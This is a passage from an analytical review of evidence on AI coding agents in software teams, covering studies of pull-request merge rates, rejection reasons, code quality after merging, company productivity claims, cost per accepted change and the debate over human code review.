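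Many of those changes were still merged. Since 32 per cent of pull requests had no human review and only 15 per cent failed to merge, at least 17 per cent were merged without human review. For some of its changes, then, the company chose an option that the production model in the economics section leaves out.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9 per cent more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

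Waiting times for merged pull requests across the company fell after a peak in 2025 because fewer of them received a written comment from a person. At the peak, the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests took at least 66 hours. For those where a person wrote a comment, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, above the earlier level of 63.

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the week after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was somewhat more likely to submit a bug fix, but also more likely to submit a new feature, by nearly the same amount. This suggests that these developers were busier, not that they were repairing more mistakes.

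These are weak tests of quality. The check on later fixes counts only fixes by the same author in the same repository within 14 days. If a customer noticed a wrong invoice after a month and another developer corrected it, the check would miss the error. He and colleagues had no data on incidents, security faults or how hard the code had become to change. Their results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but slower damage could have gone unnoticed.

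### Microsoft engineers and Cursor users

A third approach compares the same person's output in different weeks. *GitHub Copilot and developer productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) studied 16,223 Microsoft engineers. According to He and colleagues, it found that engineers produced roughly 40 per cent more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most.

Comparing each engineer with herself removes lasting differences in skill, but not differences between weeks. An engineer who spends one week in meetings and the next writing code will use Copilot more and open more pull requests in the second week, even if Copilot does not help her. The 40 per cent could therefore overstate what a company would gain by persuading people to use AI more.

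Demirer and colleagues put the productivity gains from agents at 35 to 40 per cent, citing Sarkar's *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* (2026) and Chen and colleagues' trial of OpenHands. They also describe later work by Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, which found that users sent Cursor's agent 44 per cent more messages a week after two stronger models appeared in late 2025, with most of the increase on complex tasks. This shows that people handed more work to a better agent, but the number of messages does not measure how much software resulted.

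### Do the two main studies agree?

The two main studies appear to agree. Using a model that traces the gain month by month, He and colleagues estimate that developers at the company they studied opened 55 per cent more pull requests about six months after adoption. Demirer and colleagues found a rise of 65 per cent for synchronous agents over a similar period.

The results match less closely for developers with similar levels of activity. The company's developers opened about five pull requests a week before the mandate. In the GitHub study, the average adopter of a synchronous agent opened 0.6, and 95 per cent opened about three or fewer. The company's typical developer would therefore have been among the most active people on GitHub, and the most active tenth there opened only 9 per cent more pull requests after adoption.

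Several differences could explain why the company gained more. It had unlimited access to tools, many new repositories and a public target, and its data cover all the code its developers wrote there. The GitHub study covered only public work, which may have been side projects. The two results are compatible, but they do not establish a single figure for the gain another firm could expect.

Demirer and colleagues mainly credit better models for the growing benefit, while He and colleagues emphasise each developer's accumulated use. Demirer's team followed a group that adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, and the group's gain rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025. Neither team can separate the two effects, because everyone gained experience as the models improved. When He and colleagues tested an invented model release in August 2025, it seemed to have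 as large an effect as some of the real ones.

The studies agree more clearly that there is a bottleneck after coding. Demirer and colleagues infer it from gains that shrink between writing code and releasing it, while He and colleagues observed reviewers' workloads directly. The company's experience shows that a bottleneck can ease because people check less, so a rising number of merged changes is not evidence that review has kept up.

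There is less evidence for the remedies. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer recommends smaller teams and more people for later stages such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. Neither study tested whether these changes work better than automated review.

### Who started the agents

Both studies record which tool a developer used more reliably than how the developer used it. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the synchronous agent category includes both developers who approve each edit, which is prompted assistance, and developers who hand over a whole task. The asynchronous agents are delegated agents, and developers typically gave them work by assigning an issue to Copilot or entering a task on the Codex website.

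Some of the asynchronous agents' runs may still have started automatically. The researchers linked more than 99 per cent of 694,407 pull requests by Copilot's agent to a person through the names of co-authors, reviewers and assignees. Those names don't show whether the person chose the ticket or only wrote a rule that assigned it.

The company that He and colleagues studied used Cursor and Claude Code for most of the study and added its own agents only near the end. The usage records show how much code the tools wrote, but not what started each run. Without data from the issue tracker, the researchers could not measure how long a ticket waited before work began, the delay that an automatic trigger is meant to shorten.

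## Data from public repositories

Public GitHub projects let anyone read the change an agent proposed, the comments on it, the decision to merge or close it, and the later history of the same lines. Most company data lack such a record. The agent-written pull requests in public projects probably come mostly from delegated agents, but the record seldom shows what started a run.

### How researchers find agent-written pull requests

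Copilot's agent and Cognition's Devin open pull requests through their own bot accounts. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) searched for pull requests from these three agents using branch names beginning with "codex/" and phrases such as "Generated with Claude Code". A developer can switch that phrase off, which makes the pull request look like human work.

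Most studies draw on one dataset, *AIDev* (2026), which covers 932,791 agent-written pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Almost all of the pull requests date from the first seven months of 2025. Comments, reviews and event histories are available only for a subset of 33,596 pull requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like). Codex produced 65 per cent of this subset and Claude Code just over 1 per cent. OpenAI released Codex in mid-May 2025, so an average over the subset mostly describes one product in its first weeks.

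The dataset leaves out private code and any agent work without a recognisable trace. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents almost everywhere in its sample of new projects, but concluded that much of their activity goes undetected. Undetected agent work ends up in the "human" comparison group, which makes human and agent work look more alike than they are.

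The data also rarely show what triggered a pull request. The subset has only 4,923 links between pull requests and issues, so at most 15 per cent of its pull requests have one. In Popescu and colleagues' sample, about half of Copilot's pull requests had a linked issue, compared with 8 per cent of those written by people. Even when there is a link, it doesn't show whether a person or an automated rule assigned the issue to Copilot.

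### Many pull requests, in few projects

Popescu and colleagues cite an estimate that agents open about 10 per cent of public pull requests, and count roughly 1.1 million from Codex alone between June and August 2025. Most are in tiny projects, and three quarters of the Codex pull requests they sampled were in repositories with no stars, compared with 41 per cent of the human ones.

*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 25,264 pull requests that agents wrote in 2,361 popular repositories between May and July 2025, and found a median of one or two per repository over the three months. Every repository in the sample had at least one, so the median for all popular projects would be lower and could well be zero.

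A few projects that use agents heavily raise the averages. Projects with up to five contributors averaged 50 agent-written pull requests, despite their low median, while larger projects averaged about six. Only 404 of the 2,807 popular repositories had ten or more agent-written pull requests. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79 per cent of agent-written pull requests were open at the same time as another, although only 40 per cent of repositories had such an overlap. The risk of conflicting changes is therefore concentrated in the projects that use agents most.

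These counts are already old. In *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 391 mostly small Java repositories, agents contributed to 18,375 of 114,134 pull requests, or 16 per cent. Developers merged 40 per cent of those 18,375 in the last two months of the study period.

### Acceptance depends on when the pull request opens

Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, studied popular AIDev projects and counted a pull request as accepted if it was merged and rejected if it was closed without merging. Developers accepted about 77 per cent of 31,284 agent-written pull requests and 83 per cent of 6,149 human-written ones. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, followed popular Python projects until 20 November 2025. They also estimated each agent's chance of acceptance in a typical repository,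 so that a few projects that merge nearly everything would not dominate the results.

| Author | Accepted, Nakashima and colleagues | Accepted, Python projects | Estimate for a typical Python project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 86% | 91% | 74% |
| Claude Code | 71% | 79% | 84% |
| Cursor | 75% | 55% | 64% |
| Copilot | 55% | 70% | 60% |
| Devin | 56% | 38% | 43% |
| People | 83% | About 85% | Not estimated |

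Codex has the highest raw acceptance rate but falls behind Claude Code once the statistical model adjusts for differences between repositories. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.18), and Claude Code's figures come from only about 200 pull requests. An agent's rank by raw acceptance rate therefore depends largely on which projects use it.

The products also differ in when they open pull requests. Copilot can open a draft by itself, whereas Codex opens one only after a person approves. Suppose each agent attempts ten tasks and gets six right, and only the correct work is merged. Copilot opens ten pull requests, so its merge rate is 60 per cent. A Codex user checks the results first, discards three of the four bad ones and opens seven pull requests, so Codex's merge rate is 86 per cent for work of the same quality. Merge times fit this explanation, as the median Codex pull request in Popescu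 and colleagues' sample merged within half a minute, too quickly for anyone to have reviewed it after it opened.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a fairer comparison by Watanabe and colleagues, who found that projects merged pull requests created with Claude Code less often than those the same developers wrote themselves. This controls for differences between developers, but not for differences between the tasks they gave Claude Code and the ones they did themselves.

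### Which tasks, and whether acceptance has improved

Agents build new features as well as doing routine chores. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) classifies 43 per cent of the pull requests in the popular subset as new features, 24 per cent as bug fixes and 12 per cent as documentation. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues instead grouped pull requests by subject and found that the largest groups were documentation, dependency updates and tests. Both results can be right because new features are spread over many subjects.

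Acceptance was highest, often above 80 per cent, for contained changes such as build settings, dependency updates and typing errors. It was around 60 to 80 per cent for user interfaces, logging and new functions, the group that includes business logic such as the invoice calculation. It was lowest for work on language-model features and model evaluation. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues don't give acceptance rates for people doing the same tasks, so the pattern may partly reflect that some work is harder to get accepted, whoever does it.

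To see whether acceptance improved, the researchers divided the time between each repository's first and last agent-written pull request into four equal parts. Estimated acceptance was 65, 64, 68 and 68 per cent, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Each part could last a few days in one project and months in another, so this tests whether a project gets better at using agents, not whether the agents improve. When the researchers pooled the projects and followed each agent over its own period of use, acceptance rose for Claude Code and Copilot and fell for Codex. All of these data predate the models of 2026.

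### Why developers reject them

A rejected pull request may contain perfectly good code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started with closed agent-written pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars and removed those that only bots had reviewed. From the remaining 9,799, they inspected 717 by hand. Of the 353 rejected ones:

- 126 (35.7 per cent) had visible faults, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work.
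- 110 (31.2 per cent) closed for reasons of workflow: someone else had already made the change, nobody had responded, or the author was only trying the agent out.
- 117 (33.1 per cent) gave no visible reason.

Peralta and colleagues correctly conclude that rejections overstate agents' errors, but their figure of 35.7 per cent may understate those errors because it counts no silent closures as faults. Among the 236 rejections with a visible reason, 53 per cent were for faulty code.

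One product, Devin, also has a large influence on the result. It accounts for 69 of the 110 workflow rejections, and Nakashima and colleagues point out that it can close its own pull requests after a week of inactivity. When Devin is excluded, faulty code explains 68 per cent of the rejections that have a visible reason. Inactivity is ambiguous in any case, because a maintainer may ignore a pull request when she is busy or when she saw at a glance that it wasn't worth a reply.

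Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people. They found no stated reason for rejection in 69 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 62 per cent of the people's. Their share of unexplained rejections is higher than Peralta and colleagues' partly because they relied on discussion, while Peralta's team also counted evidence such as failed tests.

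Inactivity was more common for agents (7.5 per cent against 2.8 for people), and so were pull requests opened only as experiments (2.9 against 0.9). Seven reasons appeared only for agents, including changes too large to review, but this is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems because the sample had only 109 pull requests written by people. Eight of the 545 agent-written pull requests were too large, and if the rate were the same for people, a sample of 109 would contain none about one time in five.

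Missing domain context is rarely named explicitly. In two cases, Copilot could not access information it needed, such as private data or another repository. But Watanabe and colleagues found that most stated reasons for rejecting Claude Code's work concerned the project's context, for example that the team preferred another solution.

### How often people repaired the merged ones

Peralta and colleagues also inspected 364 merged pull requests. In 28 of them, the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 28 the reviewer added commits. These repairs mostly concerned missing tests, build settings and project conventions. Another 288 showed no sign of either, and 20 were unclear. Human help was therefore visible in 15.4 per cent of the merges.

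The share was 59 per cent for Copilot (29 of 49), 23 per cent for Devin and under 1 per cent for Codex (1 of 167). The Codex figure may understate how often it needs help, because a user who spots the reversed tax calculation can correct it in the chat before the pull request exists, and the public record will then show a clean merge.

Some repair work is hidden because the pull request is eventually rejected. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a Codex pull request that stayed open for about five weeks. The developer wrote that Codex had done a decent job but "I had to fix a lot", and closed the pull request because the feature was still incomplete.

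It is also unclear how often a second person looks at the change. Raida reports that in 79 per cent of agent-written pull requests, the same person reviewed the change and committed code. Raida must be using "reviewed" loosely, because in the full popular subset only 24 per cent had a formal review, and 40 per cent had any review or comment from an account other than the author's, including bots. Many of Raida's reviewers were probably developers approving work they had requested themselves.

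### What happened to the code after merging

Popescu and colleagues checked merged code after three days, one week and three weeks. They measured survival (the share of added lines that nobody had changed) and churn (the share of code that had been added or rewritten since). Agent-written code had more churn than human code. It may have needed more correction, but agents also worked more often in small projects without stars, where any code may change quickly.

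Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for bugs in 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests and an equal number of human ones from the same repositories and periods. They searched for commits whose messages contain words such as "fix" or "crash", then traced the repaired lines back to the change that introduced them. Agent-written changes were slightly less likely to have introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the four periods, and its size was negligible even then (Cramér's V of 0.068, on a scale from 0 to 1).

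The method is too inaccurate to rule out a real difference. In an earlier evaluation, only 39 per cent of the changes it flagged had introduced a bug, and it found 67 per cent of those that had. Suppose people introduce bugs in 5 per cent of changes and agents in 10 per cent. With that accuracy, the method would flag about 11 per cent of human changes and 14 per cent of agent changes, so a doubling would look like a rise of about a quarter. Agents may also have done a larger share of safe work, such as documentation.

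A merged change can also fail without anyone filing a bug. For example, Qi and colleagues re-ran merged speed improvements that brought no gain. Slow code still gives the right answer, so later commits may never mention a fix.

### Projects that already used an AI editor

A company that already uses prompted assistance will want to know what an agent adds. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compares projects before and after their first agent-written pull request with similar projects that had not adopted an agent. It separates projects with no earlier sign of AI use from those whose files showed that developers had already used an AI editor, such as Cursor or Copilot.

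| Average change after adoption | Agent was the first AI tool (401 projects) | AI editor came first (167 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +4% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +77% | +1% (not significant) |
| Warnings from an automatic code scanner | +18% | +17% (not significant) |
| How hard the code is to follow | +35% | +35% |

The difference in commits between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. For projects that already had an AI editor, the 95 per cent interval for the change in commits runs from about −12 to +24 per cent, so a moderate gain is possible. Their commits rose by about a quarter in the first two months but were about 24 per cent below the expected level by the sixth month. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these larger, busier projects had already made the easy gains, and that review and integration held them back.

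The rise in complexity is harder to attribute to agents. In the 167 projects with an AI editor, complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent-written pull request, and the agent cannot have caused that early difference. There were also only 92 projects to compare them with. The evidence is better for the other 401 projects, where complexity rose by 21 per cent in the month of adoption and by about 49 per cent five months later. The researchers allowed for the amount of code, so growth in size alone should not explain the rise.

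Both groups contain only projects with at least ten agent-written pull requests. This excludes projects that tried an agent briefly and gave up, so the measured gain in output is probably larger than a typical adopter would see. Some of the "AI editor" projects may also have used the agents built into those editors, so the comparison does not cleanly separate prompted assistance from delegation.

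### What reviewer bots add

If people can't read everything, programs can review some of it. Programs reviewed most of the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. Automatic review is also the most common job of the self-starting agents that Lulla and colleagues found in public repositories.

Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 7,416 comments that 29 bots left on 4,532 agent-written pull requests. GPT-5.1 scored each comment from 1 to 10, and its scores agreed closely with human scores on a sample of 200. The comments averaged 8.7 for brevity but only 6.9 for relevance to the change and 7.0 for clarity. About 14 per cent of the comments dealt with bugs and 12 per cent with tests. More than half fell outside the study's categories, and many of those were about configuration or reported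 a status.

Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to merge (rank correlation 0.19, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). The comments on them were also less relevant on average (−0.20) and less clear (−0.19). These links are real but weak, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in rank.

Fatima and colleagues call the number of bot comments the "primary driver" of slow resolution, but their data cannot establish this. A large, difficult change gives a bot more to comment on and takes people longer to judge, and the correlations do not account for size. Better comments were not associated with faster merging. The study did not check whether the bots' complaints were correct or how many faults they missed, so it does not show whether a bot could replace a human reviewer. As a precaution, a team can still limit each bot to its few most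 important comments, because someone has to read them.

### Using a merge rate to decide what to leave unattended

If developers close nearly half of an agent's pull requests without merging them, somebody is spending time on work that the project doesn't use, whatever the reason for each rejection. A high merge rate is much harder to interpret, because people may have chosen easy tasks, discarded bad results early, repaired the code in a chat or merged it unread.

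For a ticket-triggered agent team, Copilot's 55 to 70 per cent is probably a better starting point than Codex's 86 to 91, because Copilot's pull requests can open before anyone has filtered the results. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes maintainers assigning issues to Copilot, and they presumably pick issues that suit it. Even Copilot's range may therefore be optimistic for a team that is sent every new bug report, including those that maintainers would have kept for themselves.

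The merge rate also leaves out runs that never produce a pull request. Suppose a rule starts agents on 100 tickets and 80 of the runs produce a pull request. If developers merge 77 per cent of those, about 62 changes go in. If 15 per cent of the merged changes needed visible help, as in Peralta and colleagues' sample, agents finished only about 52 of the 100 tickets without it. The team's dashboard would still show 77 per cent, and some of those 52 changes could be wrong.

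A company can collect the missing figures for its own agents by counting unfinished tickets, as in the trial design described earlier, and having someone re-check a random sample of merged changes a month later.

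## Company accounts and surveys

Firms publish counts of merged pull requests and estimates of time saved, often in posts that also promote a product or recruit engineers. They rarely publish how many agent runs they abandon or how many merged changes later prove wrong. Their accounts are still useful because they are among the few descriptions of agents working unattended inside large companies.

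### What five firms report

OpenAI makes the largest claim for a ticket-triggered system, Symphony. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that merged pull requests rose sixfold on some teams in the first three weeks of using it. They don't give the number of teams or their starting output. If 3 of 20 equally productive teams had a sixfold rise and the rest had none, output across all 20 would rise by 75 per cent. A backlog of easy tickets could also explain much of the increase over only three weeks.

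The meaning of the sixfold rise also depends on how much code agents were already writing. The team that built Symphony already had agents write all its code, so a comparison with its earlier output would show what the automatic trigger adds to delegation. It is unclear whether the teams with the sixfold rise had worked that way. Kotliarskyi and colleagues also say they were wrong to organise their system around sessions and merged pull requests, which are only a means to an end, but they still measure the gain in merged pull requests.

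Salesforce reports that one team moved 33 API endpoints, the addresses where other programs call a service, to a new system in 13 days. The company had estimated 231 person-days, or seven per endpoint, and calls the result 18 times faster. That figure is the estimated person-days divided by calendar days, and Salesforce doesn't say how many people took part. If five people worked on the migration throughout, it took 65 person-days, and the labour required fell by a factor of 3.6. With ten people, the factor would be 1.8.

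The work suited agents well. The team wrote rules and example migrations, let agents build, fix and check each endpoint without intervention, and added reviewers' comments to the rules. These were delegated agents, because people chose the project and no ticket started the runs. Five pull requests contained all 33 endpoints, with 21 in one of them. Salesforce says the tests for that one covered 100 per cent of the code, but coverage measures only whether tests run the code, so even the billing test that gave 216 in either order would count towards it.

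Salesforce reports that, across the company, merged pull requests per developer were 79 per cent higher in April 2026 than in April 2025, and completed work items per developer were 51 per cent higher. A machine-learning score of "Effective Output" rose by 151 per cent, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the measure. Customer-facing incidents fell by 47 per cent per merged pull request but by only about 5 per cent per developer, because each developer merged more pull requests. That would still be a good result if developers really did complete about 50 per cent more work. Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

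Stripe's *Minions* describes more fully how agents fit into daily work at the payments company. An engineer usually starts an agent, which Stripe calls a minion, by tagging it in a Slack discussion. When the test servers find an unreliable test, a program files a ticket with a button that starts a minion. A person must press the button, so this is delegation even though a program wrote the ticket. When the minion finishes, the engineer looks at the result, opens the pull request and asks a second engineer to review it.

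Stripe first reported that its coding agents, called minions, produced more than 1,000 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code, and later raised the figure to 1,300. It gives neither the total number of pull requests nor the number of agent runs. The 1,300 would be 26 per cent of merges if the weekly total were 5,000, but 6.5 per cent if it were 20,000. Stripe considers an unfinished run an excellent starting point for an engineer, but the count leaves out runs finished by hand, so it may understate how useful the agents are.

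Stripe's codebase has hundreds of millions of lines and many in-house libraries that models weren't trained on, so its account is some evidence that agents can work in a large, established codebase. But Stripe also has more than three million tests, and each of its agents works on a separate machine with no access to customer data or live services. A company without such tests and isolated machines would have to build them first. Stripe doesn't sell coding agents, but it does use both posts to recruit, ending each with an invitation to apply for a job.

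Spotify uses its agent, Honk, mainly for migrations that repeat a similar change in many places. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes running agents across thousands of software components without direct human supervision. Honk had produced more than 1,500 merged pull requests by November 2025, according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025). InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that it was producing 1,000 every ten days by March 2026.

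Such counts mean little on their own. Spotify's older maintenance system has merged more than 2.5 million automated pull requests, most of them without human involvement, according to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*. Honk would need nearly 70 years to match that number at its March rate, but it takes on harder changes than the older system, which worked best on simple ones.

A later part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* estimates that Honk saved ten engineering weeks on a migration that affected thousands of users of a dataset. If the migration took 2,000 changes and an engineering week is 40 hours, Honk saved 12 minutes per change. Anthropic (2026), which supplies the software that Honk runs on, reports a 60 per cent rise in the frequency of pull requests at Spotify, but this covers all AI use there, not just Honk.

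Ramp, a financial technology company, reports the share of merged pull requests that its agent, Inspect, wrote, rather than a count. The share was about 30 per cent in the company's main repositories by January 2026, according to InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* (2026). Linear's *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs* gives a later share of 75 per cent. People start Inspect themselves, for example from a web page, so this too is delegation. The 75 per cent share doesn't show that Ramp produces more software. Inspect could have added 300 pull requests to the 100 that people wrote, or it could have written 75 of the 100 that people would otherwise have written. Linear, which sells the issue tracker that Inspect reads, published the figure as a customer story.

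Firms whose agents disappointed them have less reason to write about the results. These five accounts show what is possible in companies with strong engineering tools, but are a poor guide to what a typical company should expect.

### What an accepted change costs

Firms say much less about their costs. Salesforce removed its engineers' token limits but doesn't say what they spent afterwards. Atlassian has announced a report that estimates cost per pull request for its customers, but hasn't published any results. The closest figure comes from the company that He and colleagues studied, where Claude Code cost about $37 per additional pull request. If developers merged 85 per cent of those, the cost was about $44 per merged pull request. That cost includes failed runs but not people's time.

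A buyer needs to include both:

cost per accepted change = (cost of all runs + cost of people's time on them) / number of changes accepted

Suppose a company tries two agents on 100 tickets each. Both agents produce 80 pull requests apiece, and a developer who costs $60 an hour spends 20 minutes on each one.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100 runs | $600 | $200 |
| Cost of reviewing 80 pull requests | $1,600 | $1,600 |
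| Changes accepted | 62 | 40 |
| Cost per accepted change | $35 | $45 |

Agent B is much cheaper to run but costs more per accepted change, because people spend as much time on its failures as on its successes. A buyer who compared prices per token or per run would choose the wrong agent.

A company can use the same reasoning to decide when an agent should stop trying. Stripe allows at most two rounds of tests on its shared servers before returning the work to the engineer, because each round uses tokens, computing power and time. Suppose a third round would cost $4, and an engineer could finish the job in half an hour for $30. The third round would be worth running only if it fixed more than about 13 per cent of the remaining failures.

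"Accepted" needs a strict definition. If reviewers spent 5 minutes on each of Agent B's pull requests instead of 20 and still merged 40, the cost per change would fall from $45 to $15, but more of the changes might be wrong. Counting only changes still in use a month later is safer, but it doesn't show whether anyone needed them. If agents file their own follow-up tickets, a company could pay less per accepted change but more in total, for work nobody would have requested.

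### A smaller estimate from Atlassian

The gain looks smaller in an estimate that isn't limited to one company. In July 2026, Atlassian reported that engineers' use of AI had risen by 65 per cent while "developer velocity" had risen by only about 10 per cent. It cited a longitudinal study but didn't give the sample, the period or a definition of velocity. The two percentages also can't be combined into a rate of return, because a 65 per cent rise in use could be an increase from 20 minutes a day to 33.

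Atlassian blames the gap on planning and review, missing context and poor coordination, and it sells products for all of these. A small gain therefore suits its argument, as a large one suits OpenAI's. The 10 per cent figure is still a good reason not to treat Salesforce's 79 per cent as normal.

### How many teams are at each stage

Survey questions rarely cover what starts an agent's run, so surveys give little evidence of how many teams have reached each stage. Atlassian surveyed more than 1,100 engineers and engineering leaders for the report *The Agentic Pivot*. Among the leaders, 94 per cent said their organisations used AI in some capacity, mostly for individual tasks such as coding and debugging.

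In a talk listed as Datadog's *Lessons Learned About Coding Agents from Millions of AI-Generated PR's*, Greptile, which sells automatic code review, reports that detectable agent-written pull requests grew from under 1 per cent of all pull requests in February 2025 to 27.6 per cent in April 2026. The latter figure could mean that every team delegates about a quarter of its changes, or that a quarter of teams delegate nearly everything.

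| Source | What it counted | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | Engineering leaders | 94% say their organisation uses AI | Stage one or later is almost universal |
| Greptile | Pull requests from 65,000 organisations | 27.6% detectably agent-written | Delegation is common |
| Atlassian | Engineering leaders | 19% say they have built a governed system for AI | Stage unclear |
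| Lulla and colleagues | 36,487 public repositories | 0.6% have confirmed self-starting agents | Automatic triggers are rare in public code |

In Atlassian's survey, 19 per cent of leaders said they had built a "governed engineering system of work for AI", and 88 per cent said they needed one. The 19 per cent is not the share of firms at stage three, because a firm could have such a system and still start every agent by hand, or start agents from tickets with no governance. Atlassian's announcement does not give the exact questions. Few managers would say they don't need something "governed", and Atlassian sells a product to firms that want such a system but haven't built one.

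These sources are enough to rank the stages by how common they are, but not to estimate a percentage for each. Prompted assistance is almost everywhere, delegation is well established, and automatic triggers are much less common. A better survey would include the question, "In the past month, did an agent begin work in your team's repository without a person starting that run?"

### The dispute over human review

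Atlassian's leaders also described a strain on review. AI was speeding up code generation for 74 per cent of them, but 78 per cent said their teams still relied on traditional peer review. People disagree sharply about human review. Some see it as the bottleneck that stops firms from benefiting from faster coding. StrongDM, for example, instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Others see it as the point where a person takes responsibility. Debian, a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require people to review every pull request.

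Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used a language model to sort the arguments in 3,100 articles and online discussions. They conclude that whether review gets better or worse with AI depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review. The paper presents a theory of what practitioners believe and doesn't test what works.

In their data from public projects, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen towards the 14 per cent typical of human-written ones. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. That developer was the only person to examine 40 per cent of agent-written pull requests, while 22 per cent of human-written ones had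 no independent check.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked reviewers themselves. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Of those who compared their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 71 per cent said they now concentrated more on design and purpose, and 14 per cent disagreed. This is the change that supporters of automation hope for, but it came with a heavier load:

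- 60 per cent saw overly large pull requests more often than before, and 13 per cent less often.
- 47 per cent more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19 per cent less often.
- 49 per cent more often met authors who couldn't explain a change, and 26 per cent less often.
- 56 per cent felt more drained by review, and 24 per cent disagreed.

Missing context in descriptions was less common than before, and missing evidence of testing was about as common. Respondents gave all these answers from memory, and only about 9 per cent of the people invited gave usable responses, so developers with strong feelings about review may be over-represented.

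Most people who used AI for review said it had made their reviews better (78 per cent) and faster (68 per cent), but no measure of AI use was associated with less difficulty in keeping up. Users reported slightly more difficulty than non-users, perhaps because people with the most work were the most likely to try it. AI reviewers also produce comments that someone has to check, and 54 per cent of respondents said the AI missed important issues at least half the time.

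Asked to choose the most helpful remedies other than AI review, respondents most often picked having authors check their own work before submitting it (27 per cent) and giving reviewers more information about the work's purpose (26 per cent). Both move work back to the person who asked for the change. Newman and colleagues measured which remedies people liked but did not measure whether the remedies reduced errors or delays.

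Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, many of them recruited through public projects. Respondents imagined a code change that had passed its automatic tests and said whether they would accept it without further explanation. If the change was described as reorganising code without altering its behaviour, 52 per cent would accept it from a person and 20 per cent from an AI. For simple clean-up work, the figures were 86 and 74 per cent.

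Some of this gap comes from the survey design, since the question about AI always followed the one about people and asked specifically about human explanation. Many respondents were open to reviewing AI-written pull requests under certain conditions. Before they would review one, 67 per cent wanted it to pass its tests, 57 per cent wanted a clear description and 42 per cent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when these things are missing. One respondent objected to a pull request that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour", which is a net loss of 50 minutes for the team even though the author's output goes up.

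Public projects are starting to write down their conditions for AI-assisted contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 per cent required human involvement and 51 per cent required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Rahman and colleagues argue that disclosure is not enough, because a reviewer also needs to know what a person checked and who will maintain the code.

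The two sides of the dispute partly have different purposes of review in mind. Tests and AI reviewers can do some of the searching for mistakes, and Spotify's automatic merges show that people don't need to read every simple, repetitive change. But a program can't be accountable to a customer for a wrong invoice, and it can't learn the billing system well enough to repair it next year, as a developer might.

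Responsibility is harder to assign when a ticket starts the agent. A Stripe engineer who starts a minion can explain why she wanted the change, and a colleague then reviews it. If a rule starts an agent on the invoice complaint, the reviewer may be the first developer to think about the problem, so she has to act as both author and reviewer. A team can avoid this by having the rule name a developer who must understand, explain and maintain each change, and by asking someone else to review it. This uses some of the time the automatic trigger saved, so the company should include that time in the cost of each accepted change.

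## Incident reports: what has gone wrong at each stage

People write incident reports only after something has gone wrong, so these reports have the opposite bias to company accounts. They are still the best source on how an agent's permissions and a missing check can combine to do damage, which surveys and benchmarks seldom cover.

### Prompted assistance: advice from an outdated wiki

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. During one of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Amazon says only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon does not say which incident this was or what damage it did, so its statement does not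 link the six-hour outage to AI.

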